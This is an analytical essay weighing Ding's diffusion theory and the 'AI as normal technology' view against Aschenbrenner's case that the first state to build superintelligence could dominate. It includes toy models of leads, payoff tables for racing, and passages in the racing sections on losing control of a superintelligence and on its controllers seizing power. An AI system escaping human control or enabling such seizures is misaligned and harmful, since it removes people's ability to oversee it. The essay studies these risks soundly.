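# Does AI's power come from its spread or from being first? Diffusion theory, AI as normal technology, and the race for superintelligence

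## Up to 2024: Ding's theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Governments and researchers disagree about how a state turns artificial intelligence (AI) into power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues from economic history that states have gained power from major technologies more by spreading them through their economies than by inventing them first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on Ding's work to argue that AI will change society over decades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and others argue that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage before any slow spread matters. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. It exceeds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most cognitive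 work about as well as people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough for complete world domination.

Ding set out the theory at length in his 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* followed in 2024. By power, Ding mainly means economic power. He explained in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode about the book, that a state can convert economic strength into military strength and reputation.

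### General-purpose technologies

The theory applies only to general-purpose technologies, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described in 1995 as "engines of growth". The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, take three defining features from this literature. A general-purpose technology has great scope for continual improvement. It is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it for many purposes, which rules out screws because nearly every industry uses them but only to fasten things together. Finally, a general-purpose technology has strong complementarities with other technologies, so most of its benefit arrives only after other machines and ways of working have changed to suit it.

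Factory electrification is the standard illustration. Inventors had a practical dynamo, or electric generator, by the early 1870s. At the time, a factory ran on one large steam engine that drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained very little. The gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Electric motors supplied slightly under 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent by 1919. The full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s, roughly five decades after the dynamo. Computers showed a similar lag. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom followed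 in the 1990s.

Some economic historians question how much electrification raised productivity. Ding and Dafoe cite one such study, which compares five industrial countries. They also note that German factories adopted electric power about as fast as American ones but were still less productive. Diffusion in Ding's sense therefore has to mean using a technology well, which is harder to measure than the number of motors.

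### Diffusion against leading sectors

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, an older account of how technology makes states powerful. It holds that a state rises by monopolising innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The political scientist Daniel Drezner summarised it by saying that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", a line repeated in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. In an interview with The Wire China, a business magazine, Ding explained the logic by comparing a country to a firm with a new smartphone. The country can briefly sell its new technology to the whole world without competition. It reinvests the monopoly profits, and by the time rivals catch up, its economy has pulled ahead.

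In the same interview, Ding distinguished between invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical application) and diffusion (its adoption across a population of users). Ding thinks most analysis of technology and world politics stops at innovation. The two theories differ in three ways, so they favour different institutions.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
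|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the industry is new | Late, often after decades |
| Where the edge lies | Monopoly on innovation | Adoption across the economy |
| How widely growth is spread | A few industries | A great many industries |
| Which institutions help | Elite research and protection of key inventions | Training for large numbers of ordinary engineers |

Ding's column follows from the features of a general-purpose technology. The gains come late because other machines and workplaces have to change first. One country can't keep its innovations to itself in a field as broad as electricity or AI, so rivals end up with much the same basic advances and differ in how thoroughly they use them. Growth is widespread because it comes from modest improvements in many industries.

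A toy calculation, not taken from Ding, illustrates how little a head start can matter under his theory. Suppose country A begins adopting a technology two years before country B, but A extends it to only 2 percent of its economy each year while B extends it to 4 percent. B catches up four years after A began, when both have reached 8 percent, and by year 10 B is at 32 percent and A at 20. If each year's benefit is proportional to adoption, B's total benefit passes A's shortly before year 7. If A's head start is four years, B catches up in year 8, and its total benefit passes A's shortly before year 14.

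Real adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, but ignoring that matters much less than assuming that the two adoption rates are fixed. Under that assumption, nothing A gains in its first years speeds up its own adoption or lets it hold back B's. People who expect superintelligence to give a decisive strategic advantage reject this assumption.

If the rate of adoption decides the outcome, the theory must also explain why rates differ. Thousands of firms have to adapt the technology to their own trade, and they need people with the skills to do it. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education systems and technical associations that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. An engineering discipline turns the knowledge of a few experts into standard routines that people of ordinary ability can learn and apply in a new industry. Ding accepts that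 national income, common technical standards and competition between firms also affect diffusion, but he concentrates on skills because he thinks they influence all the other factors.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two theories on three periods when one economy overtook another or seemed about to. For each period, he lists the candidate leading sectors and general-purpose technologies and asks which theory's pattern of timing, advantage and breadth better fits the historical record. He then considers rival explanations, such as pressure from foreign military threats.

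The textbook case for leading sectors is Britain between about 1780 and 1840, especially its cotton textiles and the spinning jenny. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) sides with economic historians who give more weight to the adoption of iron machinery across many trades. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an episode of the economics podcast The New Bazaar, Ding argued that Britain had no real advantage in heroic inventors and that France produced many of the major breakthroughs. Britain's rivals also trained their top scientists and engineers better. But Britain had mechanics' institutes, some of which held night lectures, and similar bodies that taught applied mechanics to a much larger part of the population.

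The United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914. Ding credits machine tools, which could cut metal and wood precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. The most sophisticated machinery came from elsewhere, but American makers of everything from sewing machines to bicycles adopted the method, and by 1907 American manufacturing had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German manufacturing. Land-grant colleges and technical institutes supplied the mechanical engineers, and common standards for screw threads and other components helped the method spread between industries.

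Chemicals give a sharper comparison because a rival, Germany, led in innovation. Germany made the great majority of the world's synthetic dyes, and the United States sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. According to leading-sector theory, Germany should have gained more economically. But American universities created chemical engineering, which treats manufacturing as a set of steps, such as distilling and filtering, that recur from one plant to another. Its graduates could work in petroleum, glass, ceramics, metallurgy or food processing. Although Germany had the better chemists, chemical methods spread through more of the American economy. Germany also overtook Britain in this period, but Ding claims that its dominance in dyes did not bring it overall leadership in productivity.

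Japan's challenge, from 1960 to 2000, is the most informative of the three cases because Japan never overtook the United States as expected. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) describes how much American policymakers feared Japan in the 1980s. If leading sectors decide who rises, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because it fell behind in using computers, especially in services. Its education ministry tried to control the software curriculum centrally, and restrictive immigration policy cut the country off from foreign programmers, while American universities adapted their courses locally and American firms hired from abroad.

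In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), reviewers test this reading and Ding replies. David Kang, an international relations scholar, objects that Japan's population was always too small for it to match the American economy, and attributes its later stagnation to political unwillingness to reform. Ding answers that power depends on economic size and efficiency together, and that Japan came close to the United States on both, with GDP per head peaking at around 85 percent of the American level and total GDP at 71 percent in the early 1990s. This is a fair defence of treating Japan as a serious challenger, but it does not rule out other causes of the slowdown, so the case is stronger evidence against leading-sector theory than for diffusion theory.

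The choice of technology is a weaker point. Lists of general-purpose technologies nearly always include the steam engine and electricity, yet Ding credits Britain's rise mainly to cheap iron and that of the United States to machine tools. The reason is timing. Electricity did not have its full effect on productivity until the 1920s, too late to have put the United States ahead of Britain by 1914. But when a technology takes this long to raise productivity, a historian has some freedom to pick whichever broad technology fits the dates. Drezner's review raises a related problem for predictions. Without a way to identify general-purpose technologies in advance, he argues, the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Ding's evidence that AI is such a technology is suggestive. Machine-learning patents are cited by patents from a much wider range of fields than biotechnology patents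 are, and a wide range of industries advertise for AI skills.

Three cases also cannot separate the effect of skill infrastructure from the effects of other differences between these countries. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also in the Drezner and colleagues roundtable, criticize Ding for not saying beforehand which training institutions will work, and Ding concedes that he does not specify the precise arrangements. The book adds a statistical comparison across a larger group of countries, but it covers only software-engineering skills and the spread of computers. The evidence that a technology's spread leads to national power still comes from the historical cases.

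### Electricity and military power

Ding and Dafoe make a similar argument about military power in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2023. A single new weapon can sometimes shift the balance of power quickly, but they argue that general-purpose technologies usually do not. These technologies strengthen armed forces through many applications at once, and indirectly by raising what a country's industry can produce. Their largest effects come after a long delay. They also favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology, because most of the talent and investment goes there.

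Commentators in the 1890s expected electricity to yield a war-winning weapon, such as a ray that would kill whole armies, but it instead entered warfare through searchlights, telegraphs, the firing of naval guns from a central position and, above all, radio. Even Bradley Fiske, the American naval officer who did most to promote electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. The German air force had a complete set of radio equipment in 1938, fifty years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves. Electrified factories also changed the scale of war. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

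Ding and Dafoe test the claim about civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military jammed Japanese radio in 1904, one of the first uses of electronic warfare. It also paid for research, trained specialists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical firms and depended on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments. At Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany took about 100,000 prisoners, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans could also read Russian marching orders because the Russians had not encrypted them.

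Russia's general backwardness could explain the same result, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, a technology with few uses outside war. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, the best of which matched foreign designs. This comparison only partly rules out backwardness as the explanation, because a navy needs few skilled people to run a few dozen submarines, whereas communications for a mass army would strain a poor country whether or not radio belonged to a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe warn against generalising far from a single case.

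For AI, they expect improvements in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing to matter more together than autonomous weapons. They calculate that a delay as long as electricity's would last until around the 2050s, counting from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s. The delay could be shorter, they add, because some evidence suggests that each new general-purpose technology has raised productivity sooner than the last.

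### Ding on AI and the rivalry with China

In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding expects AI to spread through the economy gradually, probably over decades, and he thinks the United States is better placed than China to manage this. His preferred measure of skill infrastructure counts the universities that employ at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, a deliberately low bar. For 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 such universities and China had 29. On one index of access to information and communication technologies, China ranked 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States. Across a wider set of indicators, Ding found that China ranked around tenth in the world for its capacity to innovate and in the forties for its capacity to diffuse innovations. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he told the Senate intelligence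 committee that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower". He was still making the case for diffusion over invention in *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), a Good Authority podcast episode.

These indicators measure readiness through universities, cloud computing and industrial software, but none counts the firms that use AI well. Ding also acknowledges that China can move very fast when the government is willing to bear the cost, as with high-speed rail, or when consumers adopt something cheap, as with mobile payments. AI might spread more like mobile payments than like industrial software, in which case the indicators would be misleading.

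Ding's policy advice runs against what he calls a bipartisan consensus in Washington. He doubts that export controls on advanced chips can cut China off from AI, because past industrial revolutions suggest to him that no country can monopolise a foundational technology. He would rather see the United States pay for AI training at community colleges and for field services that help small manufacturers adopt new methods. He thinks such measures are neglected for political reasons, since chip factories have a concentrated lobby and slightly better technical education for everyone has none. In his view, controls that worked could even be dangerous, because a rising power whose growth stalls may become more aggressive.

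Ding told The New Bazaar in December 2024 that the main resistance to his work came from the American national security community. Their counterargument starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. A state might suddenly have the equivalent of a hundred million programmers, able to mount cyberattacks and secure a decisive military advantage. Ding replied that diffusion would still be slow, because people would have to monitor and deploy such systems and reorganise their work around them. He reasons from past technologies that AI resembles, while his critics reason from what they see inside the leading laboratories, and he considered neither approach "definitively wrong". His reply is more convincing about commerce than about war. A state can launch a cyberattack without first reorganising its economy,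 and his best evidence on military power comes from electricity, which, unlike the AI his critics describe, could not do research to improve itself.

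## From June 2024: the argument that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that detailed the national security objection Ding answered that December. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner in April, by his account because he sought outside comments on a safety document that the company considered sensitive. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, so he had a financial interest in his predictions coming true.

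Each step of the argument depends on the one before. Companies build AGI around 2027. Copies of it take over AI research and make about a decade of progress in a year, which produces superintelligence. Superintelligence then designs new weapons, and the state that controls it gains military dominance even over nuclear powers.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner based the date on "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. In the opening essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimated that it grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected about five more by the end of 2027, plus the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work alone for weeks. He concluded that the world was on course for AGI by then, meaning a system that could do an AI researcher's whole job.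 He also wrote that the error bars were large and that a shortage of training data could stall progress. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But a later date would only postpone the remaining steps of the argument.

The next step is recursive self-improvement. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate because researchers do it entirely on computers. They read papers, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results, so automating their work doesn't require robots.

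He then estimates how many automated researchers there could be. Tens of millions of AI chips, at 2024 prices and speeds, could produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Setting half the chips aside for experiments leaves the equivalent of roughly 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory. Aschenbrenner assumes this increase in effort would speed up progress only tenfold. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so ten years of progress, or five orders of magnitude, would take one year.

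Aschenbrenner assumes that progress would speed up by much less than the increase in research effort because of bottlenecks, which are steps outside the AI system that limit how fast its abilities take effect. The main one is computing power for experiments. His friend James Bradbury objected that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning yet add little to progress at the frontier, apparently because they lack the chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics work on other problems and don't know what the leading laboratories know. He also thinks automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

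Another worry is that new ideas become harder to find, which Aschenbrenner answers with a rough calculation. Over four years, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient, while the research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency lets a laboratory run 100 times as many automated researchers, and the next such gain requires only ten times as many, each gain supplies more research effort than the next one requires.

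Aschenbrenner's calculation attributes all of the progress to researchers. But he himself estimates that computing power grew about as fast as algorithms improved, so researchers also had far more of it for experiments. A year-long burst of progress would have to rely on roughly the chips that already existed. He can fairly reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but how much this would make up for the shortage of chips is an empirical question.

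Forethought, a research organisation, analyses the same loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* and points out that software improvements alone could be especially rapid because manufacturing would not limit them. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that self-improvement would escape outside limits. Aschenbrenner himself allows for a slower version, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, at least 3 times in 2027–28 and 10 times in 2028–29.

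### What a lead would be worth

At ten times the former pace, six months of research equals five years of earlier progress. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews with AI researchers that suggest a speed-up of between two and twenty times, which would make a six-month lead worth one to ten years of progress at the earlier pace.

The table assumes that one state is six months ahead of another in AI, that each state's progress becomes ten times faster once it reaches the same level, and that the improvements run out after a decade's worth. It counts progress in years at the old pace, starting from the follower's position when the leader speeds up.

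| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 18 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The gap grows tenfold in the first six months, stays constant for the next six and then closes. The leader therefore has to use its advantage within about a year, or turn it into a lasting one. If improvements do not run out, the gap stays at five years' worth of progress, even though the follower is never more than six months behind in calendar time.

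In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his essay on military power, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to connect a lead in AI research to war, which depends on weapons that armed forces have built and know how to use. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991 and roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

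If technology advances ten times faster, a lead of two to three years is equivalent to 20 to 30 years at the old pace, and a one-year lead to only ten. But the coalition's weapons were already in service, with trained crews. The conversion leaves out testing, production, training and the reorganisation of forces, which Ding and Dafoe found to be the slow part of military electrification. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military development into less than a decade, but concedes that robotics and physical testing could add a few years. A delay that affects both sides equally wouldn't erase the lead, but it would give the weaker side years to steal designs, prepare defences or attack.

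The economic version of the claim has a similar gap. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more once robots can do physical work, and that within a decade the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals'. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent, the first is about ten times larger after ten years. But if the second also starts growing at 30 percent after two years, the first stays only about 60 percent larger. With two doublings a year, which Aschenbrenner also considers possible, the same two-year delay would leave the first about 15 times larger. A country with a short head start therefore needs extraordinarily fast growth, or some way to stop others from copying it, to outgrow the rest of the world.

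### Ways around slow diffusion

The argument's main answer to diffusion theory is self-improvement. Ding holds that a lead in building the most capable AI matters little because rivals soon have the same basic advances. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leader uses its first advance to produce the next one faster, which requires AI to transform only one small occupation, AI research. He accepts the economists' point that unautomated tasks hold back the rest, and remarks that people may still be getting haircuts as usual while AI research accelerates. So Ding could be right about the wider economy but wrong about who gains power.

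The argument also relies on military uses that don't need economy-wide adoption. Aschenbrenner writes that the first superintelligences might suffice for these "even before being broadly deployed". They might disable a rival's armed forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms, or design biological weapons. Hacking is the most plausible way to gain an advantage without diffusion, because drones and pathogens must still be produced and delivered. But an attacker would struggle to know in advance whether a cyberattack would disable enough of a rival's forces, and a partial failure could invite retaliation.

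Situational Awareness accepts that the AI models of the next few years would need "tons of schlep", or tedious work, to fit into companies. But Aschenbrenner expects a later "drop-in remote worker" that would join video calls, message colleagues and use the same software as everyone else, making it "dramatically easier to integrate". Companies might adopt it before they had made full use of the earlier models, so its economic value could arrive in a sudden jump. He limits this claim to jobs that people can do remotely, and grants that regulation could slow adoption in medicine and law.

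Such an automated worker would remove one obstacle to diffusion, since a firm could hire it without rebuilding its systems. But the firm might miss the larger gains that come from reorganising, just as factories gained little from electric motors until their owners changed the layout. The military argument could still hold, because it requires only that AI laboratories adopt these workers.

### Defeating nuclear deterrence

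Iraq had no nuclear weapons when it was defeated in 1991, but a state that has them can still destroy its enemy's cities when it is losing a war. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome even this. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage the weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. As a recent example of missile defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent. If those missiles had been nuclear, three would still have got through. A state trying to disarm a nuclear rival would need to be nearly certain of succeeding on its first attempt.

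In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for a decisive military advantage: AI must defeat nuclear deterrence, and its capabilities must leap ahead extremely rapidly or suddenly. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see what was coming and could build their own systems or interfere with the leader's. Katzke and Futerman add, citing Ding and Dafoe, that the benefits of gradual development would probably spread across borders, so a state could keep rough military parity without being at the forefront.

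Aschenbrenner has a reasonable answer on speed. During a year of very fast research, a laboratory might do only one or two large training runs, each incorporating several orders of magnitude of improvement, so its systems could advance in jumps. His answer on deterrence, that nobody knows what compressing decades of military research would produce, is weaker. It is true but does not show that the research would produce a reliable way to disarm a nuclear power.

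The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could frustrate such attempts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is less willing to rule out their success. It compares people speculating about the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to be cautious about any firm prediction, including Aschenbrenner's that it would be "no contest". A decisive strategic advantage remains possible, but there is no sound basis for calling it likely.

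### Whether to race

Others soon made similar proposals. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman quote both, then argue that the assumptions used to justify a race are also the best reasons to avoid one.

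If superintelligence would end a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before anyone finishes building it. That reason grows stronger if the rival's spying fails, and if the spying succeeds, the rival keeps pace and the leader gains little. A system able to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and the rapid progress needed to get so far ahead would leave little time to develop controls. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power at home. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this last danger, writing that whoever controls superintelligence might be able to overthrow the American government.

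Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would readily start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed state over research that looks harmless would be a huge gamble. They think the risk of war would rise if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. A state whose advantage becomes obvious only late might therefore avoid attack, although it would also have less time to use that advantage.

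Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". He still rejects a treaty, because he thinks cheating would be too tempting. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain a decisive edge by secretly building more. A secret AI programme could provide that edge if a lead of a few months were decisive. He proposes that the democracies build a lead of about two years and, once their victory is clear, offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules.

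Whether a treaty could hold depends partly on whether each state would still want to race if it could trust the other not to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state in each version.

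| | Racing view, as a prisoner's dilemma | Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The disagreement is over whether winning unopposed is better than mutual restraint. People who expect to control superintelligence and avoid a war will think it is. Katzke and Futerman disagree because they think even the winner would face the dangers described above.

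If they are right, how much trust a state needs still depends on how strongly it prefers mutual restraint. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. In the right-hand column, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back when *p* is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth 2.5 instead of 10, *p* would have to exceed two in three. Katzke and Futerman write that their analysis holds even for a mild preference for restraint, but with a preference that mild, the two states would need considerable confidence in each other.

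Katzke and Futerman recognise how restraint can fail. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China builds one if they don't. A government that cares only about national survival would go ahead. They propose inspections to lower the second probability, and they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This may be optimistic, because the automated researchers in Aschenbrenner's account run on the same kind of chips that serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

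Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind racing: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it would give a decisive strategic advantage, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other state is racing or about to race. They argue that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe too far even if all four held. They also question the second assumption, since the winner might not be able to dominate the losers completely, partly because espionage could make any advantage short-lived. They question the fourth because, without a decisive advantage, competitors can catch up, so they argue there is no race in the strict sense, just as "there is no GDP race".

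A supporter of racing can answer that an advantage well short of world domination could still decide a regional war, and that tighter security could make a lead last longer. Aschenbrenner stresses security for this reason. He thought in 2024 that China could easily steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, and that someone could explain the essentials in an hour's call. If so, American spending on a frontier lead would also help China until the laboratories became much more secure.

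Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing, and they fear that talk of a race could create one. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if its government believed a few months could decide the country's survival. Aschenbrenner compares China to Google in late 2022, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared but was competing seriously a year and a half later. China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. This is a sound argument for preparing for a Chinese effort, but the United States can prepare without being the first to race.

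The two sides disagree most directly about safety. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could use part of its lead to make superintelligence controllable, perhaps by pausing for six months, while a country two months ahead could not. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan relies on China neither attacking beforehand nor refusing the American terms afterwards. It also relies on Washington choosing to use the lead for safety, and they see little concern for safety in the Trump administration. They would prefer the two countries to work together on safety research, and want the United States to share its results even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither country wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal.

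Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so any restriction on its development would be temporary. A supporter of Aschenbrenner's case for racing can conclude that somebody will build it in the end and that a cautious country had better be first. This holds only if the country stays cautious while it races, and a close race would give it the strongest reasons to abandon caution.

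## From April 2025: AI as a normal technology, and the objections to it

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They focus on the offices, hospitals and legislatures that have to absorb AI, whereas Aschenbrenner places the decisive events inside a few AI laboratories.

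### From a language model to a changed society

The essay divides AI's path into invention, innovation and diffusion, and splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. At a World Bank conference, Narayanan traced AI for programming through the resulting four stages.

| Stage | Example | What limits the speed | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention: new AI methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
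| Innovation: products people can use | An AI code editor | Capable models are often unreliable | Studies of how much a product helps |
| Early adoption: individuals start using them | People making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and risky uses need caution | Surveys |
| Adaptation: society reorganises around them | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms must change | Economic indicators |

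A language model may solve most programming puzzles on a benchmark and still break a large program, so a company building a code editor with it has to add checks and handle unusual cases. Once the editor works, people with no training can ask it for a simple app, but they have to learn what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. Extreme personalisation, where people have software made to fit their own needs, would also require software companies to change what they sell.

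Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the pace of invention is limited too. They point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and they cite a study of more than a billion citations which found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. A large increase in AI-written research might therefore add less than its volume suggests.

Slow adoption can also hold back innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this loop took two decades because developers could expand testing only as far as safety allowed.

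Narayanan and Kapoor use "innovation" to mean building products that use a technology, while Ding uses it to mean pioneering the technology. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, using a language model to power a better legal research tool is innovation in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. The tenth company to build such a tool is still innovating in their sense, but in Ding's sense it is mostly helping AI to spread. Ding's claim that innovation matters less than diffusion is therefore not an argument against building products.

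### The evidence in 2025

Most of the essay's evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to inform decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a health-records company, built a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

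"AI as Normal Technology" cites an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI. That use covered only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that an hour of work with AI produced as much as an hour and a quarter without it.

The same survey found that generative AI reached 40 percent of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20 percent within three years of theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people used each technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, objects that a survey of adults misses companies that build AI into their own systems. The figures show how shallow use was less than two years after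 ChatGPT appeared, but they are weak evidence of how quickly it would deepen.

### What the essay takes from Ding

The caption of the essay's first figure, which cites Ding's 2024 book, says that AI, like other general-purpose technologies, has its impact when improvements are "diffused through productive sectors of the economy", rather than when methods and capabilities improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe their framework as an adaptation of the classic theory of how innovations spread, with some influence from Ding. Narayanan's presentation urges governments to promote diffusion through workforce training and AI literacy, much as Ding recommends community colleges.

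Narayanan and Kapoor also resist describing AI as an arms race. They accept that races to deploy unsafe AI might happen, but expect them within particular sectors, which regulators can address one at a time. They compare AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations, whose dangers fell on the people living nearby and provoked a backlash. As of 2025, they thought American talk of a race with China was mainly about building models, and they saw no similar rush to adopt AI carelessly.

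The American military is a counterexample. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since ordered it to integrate AI into various systems because, in words quoted by Lawfare, "speed wins". The essay explicitly sets military AI aside as a separate concern. That is reasonable in an account of economic change, but a decisive strategic advantage would probably come from military AI.

### Three claims that people merge

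Readers who cite Ding and the essay together can easily treat three separate claims as one: that AI's effects will be slow, that diffusion decides which state gains, and that no state can win a decisive advantage by being first.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that AI's effects will be slow, while Ding argues mainly that diffusion decides which countries gain. Ding also expects AI to spread gradually, but his theory compares countries, so it could hold even if all of them adopted AI within ten years and one did so more thoroughly. The effects could also be slow even if Ding's theory were wrong. If AI spread over forty years while a few American companies collected fees from every other country, the gains would go to those monopolists, as leading-sector theory predicts.

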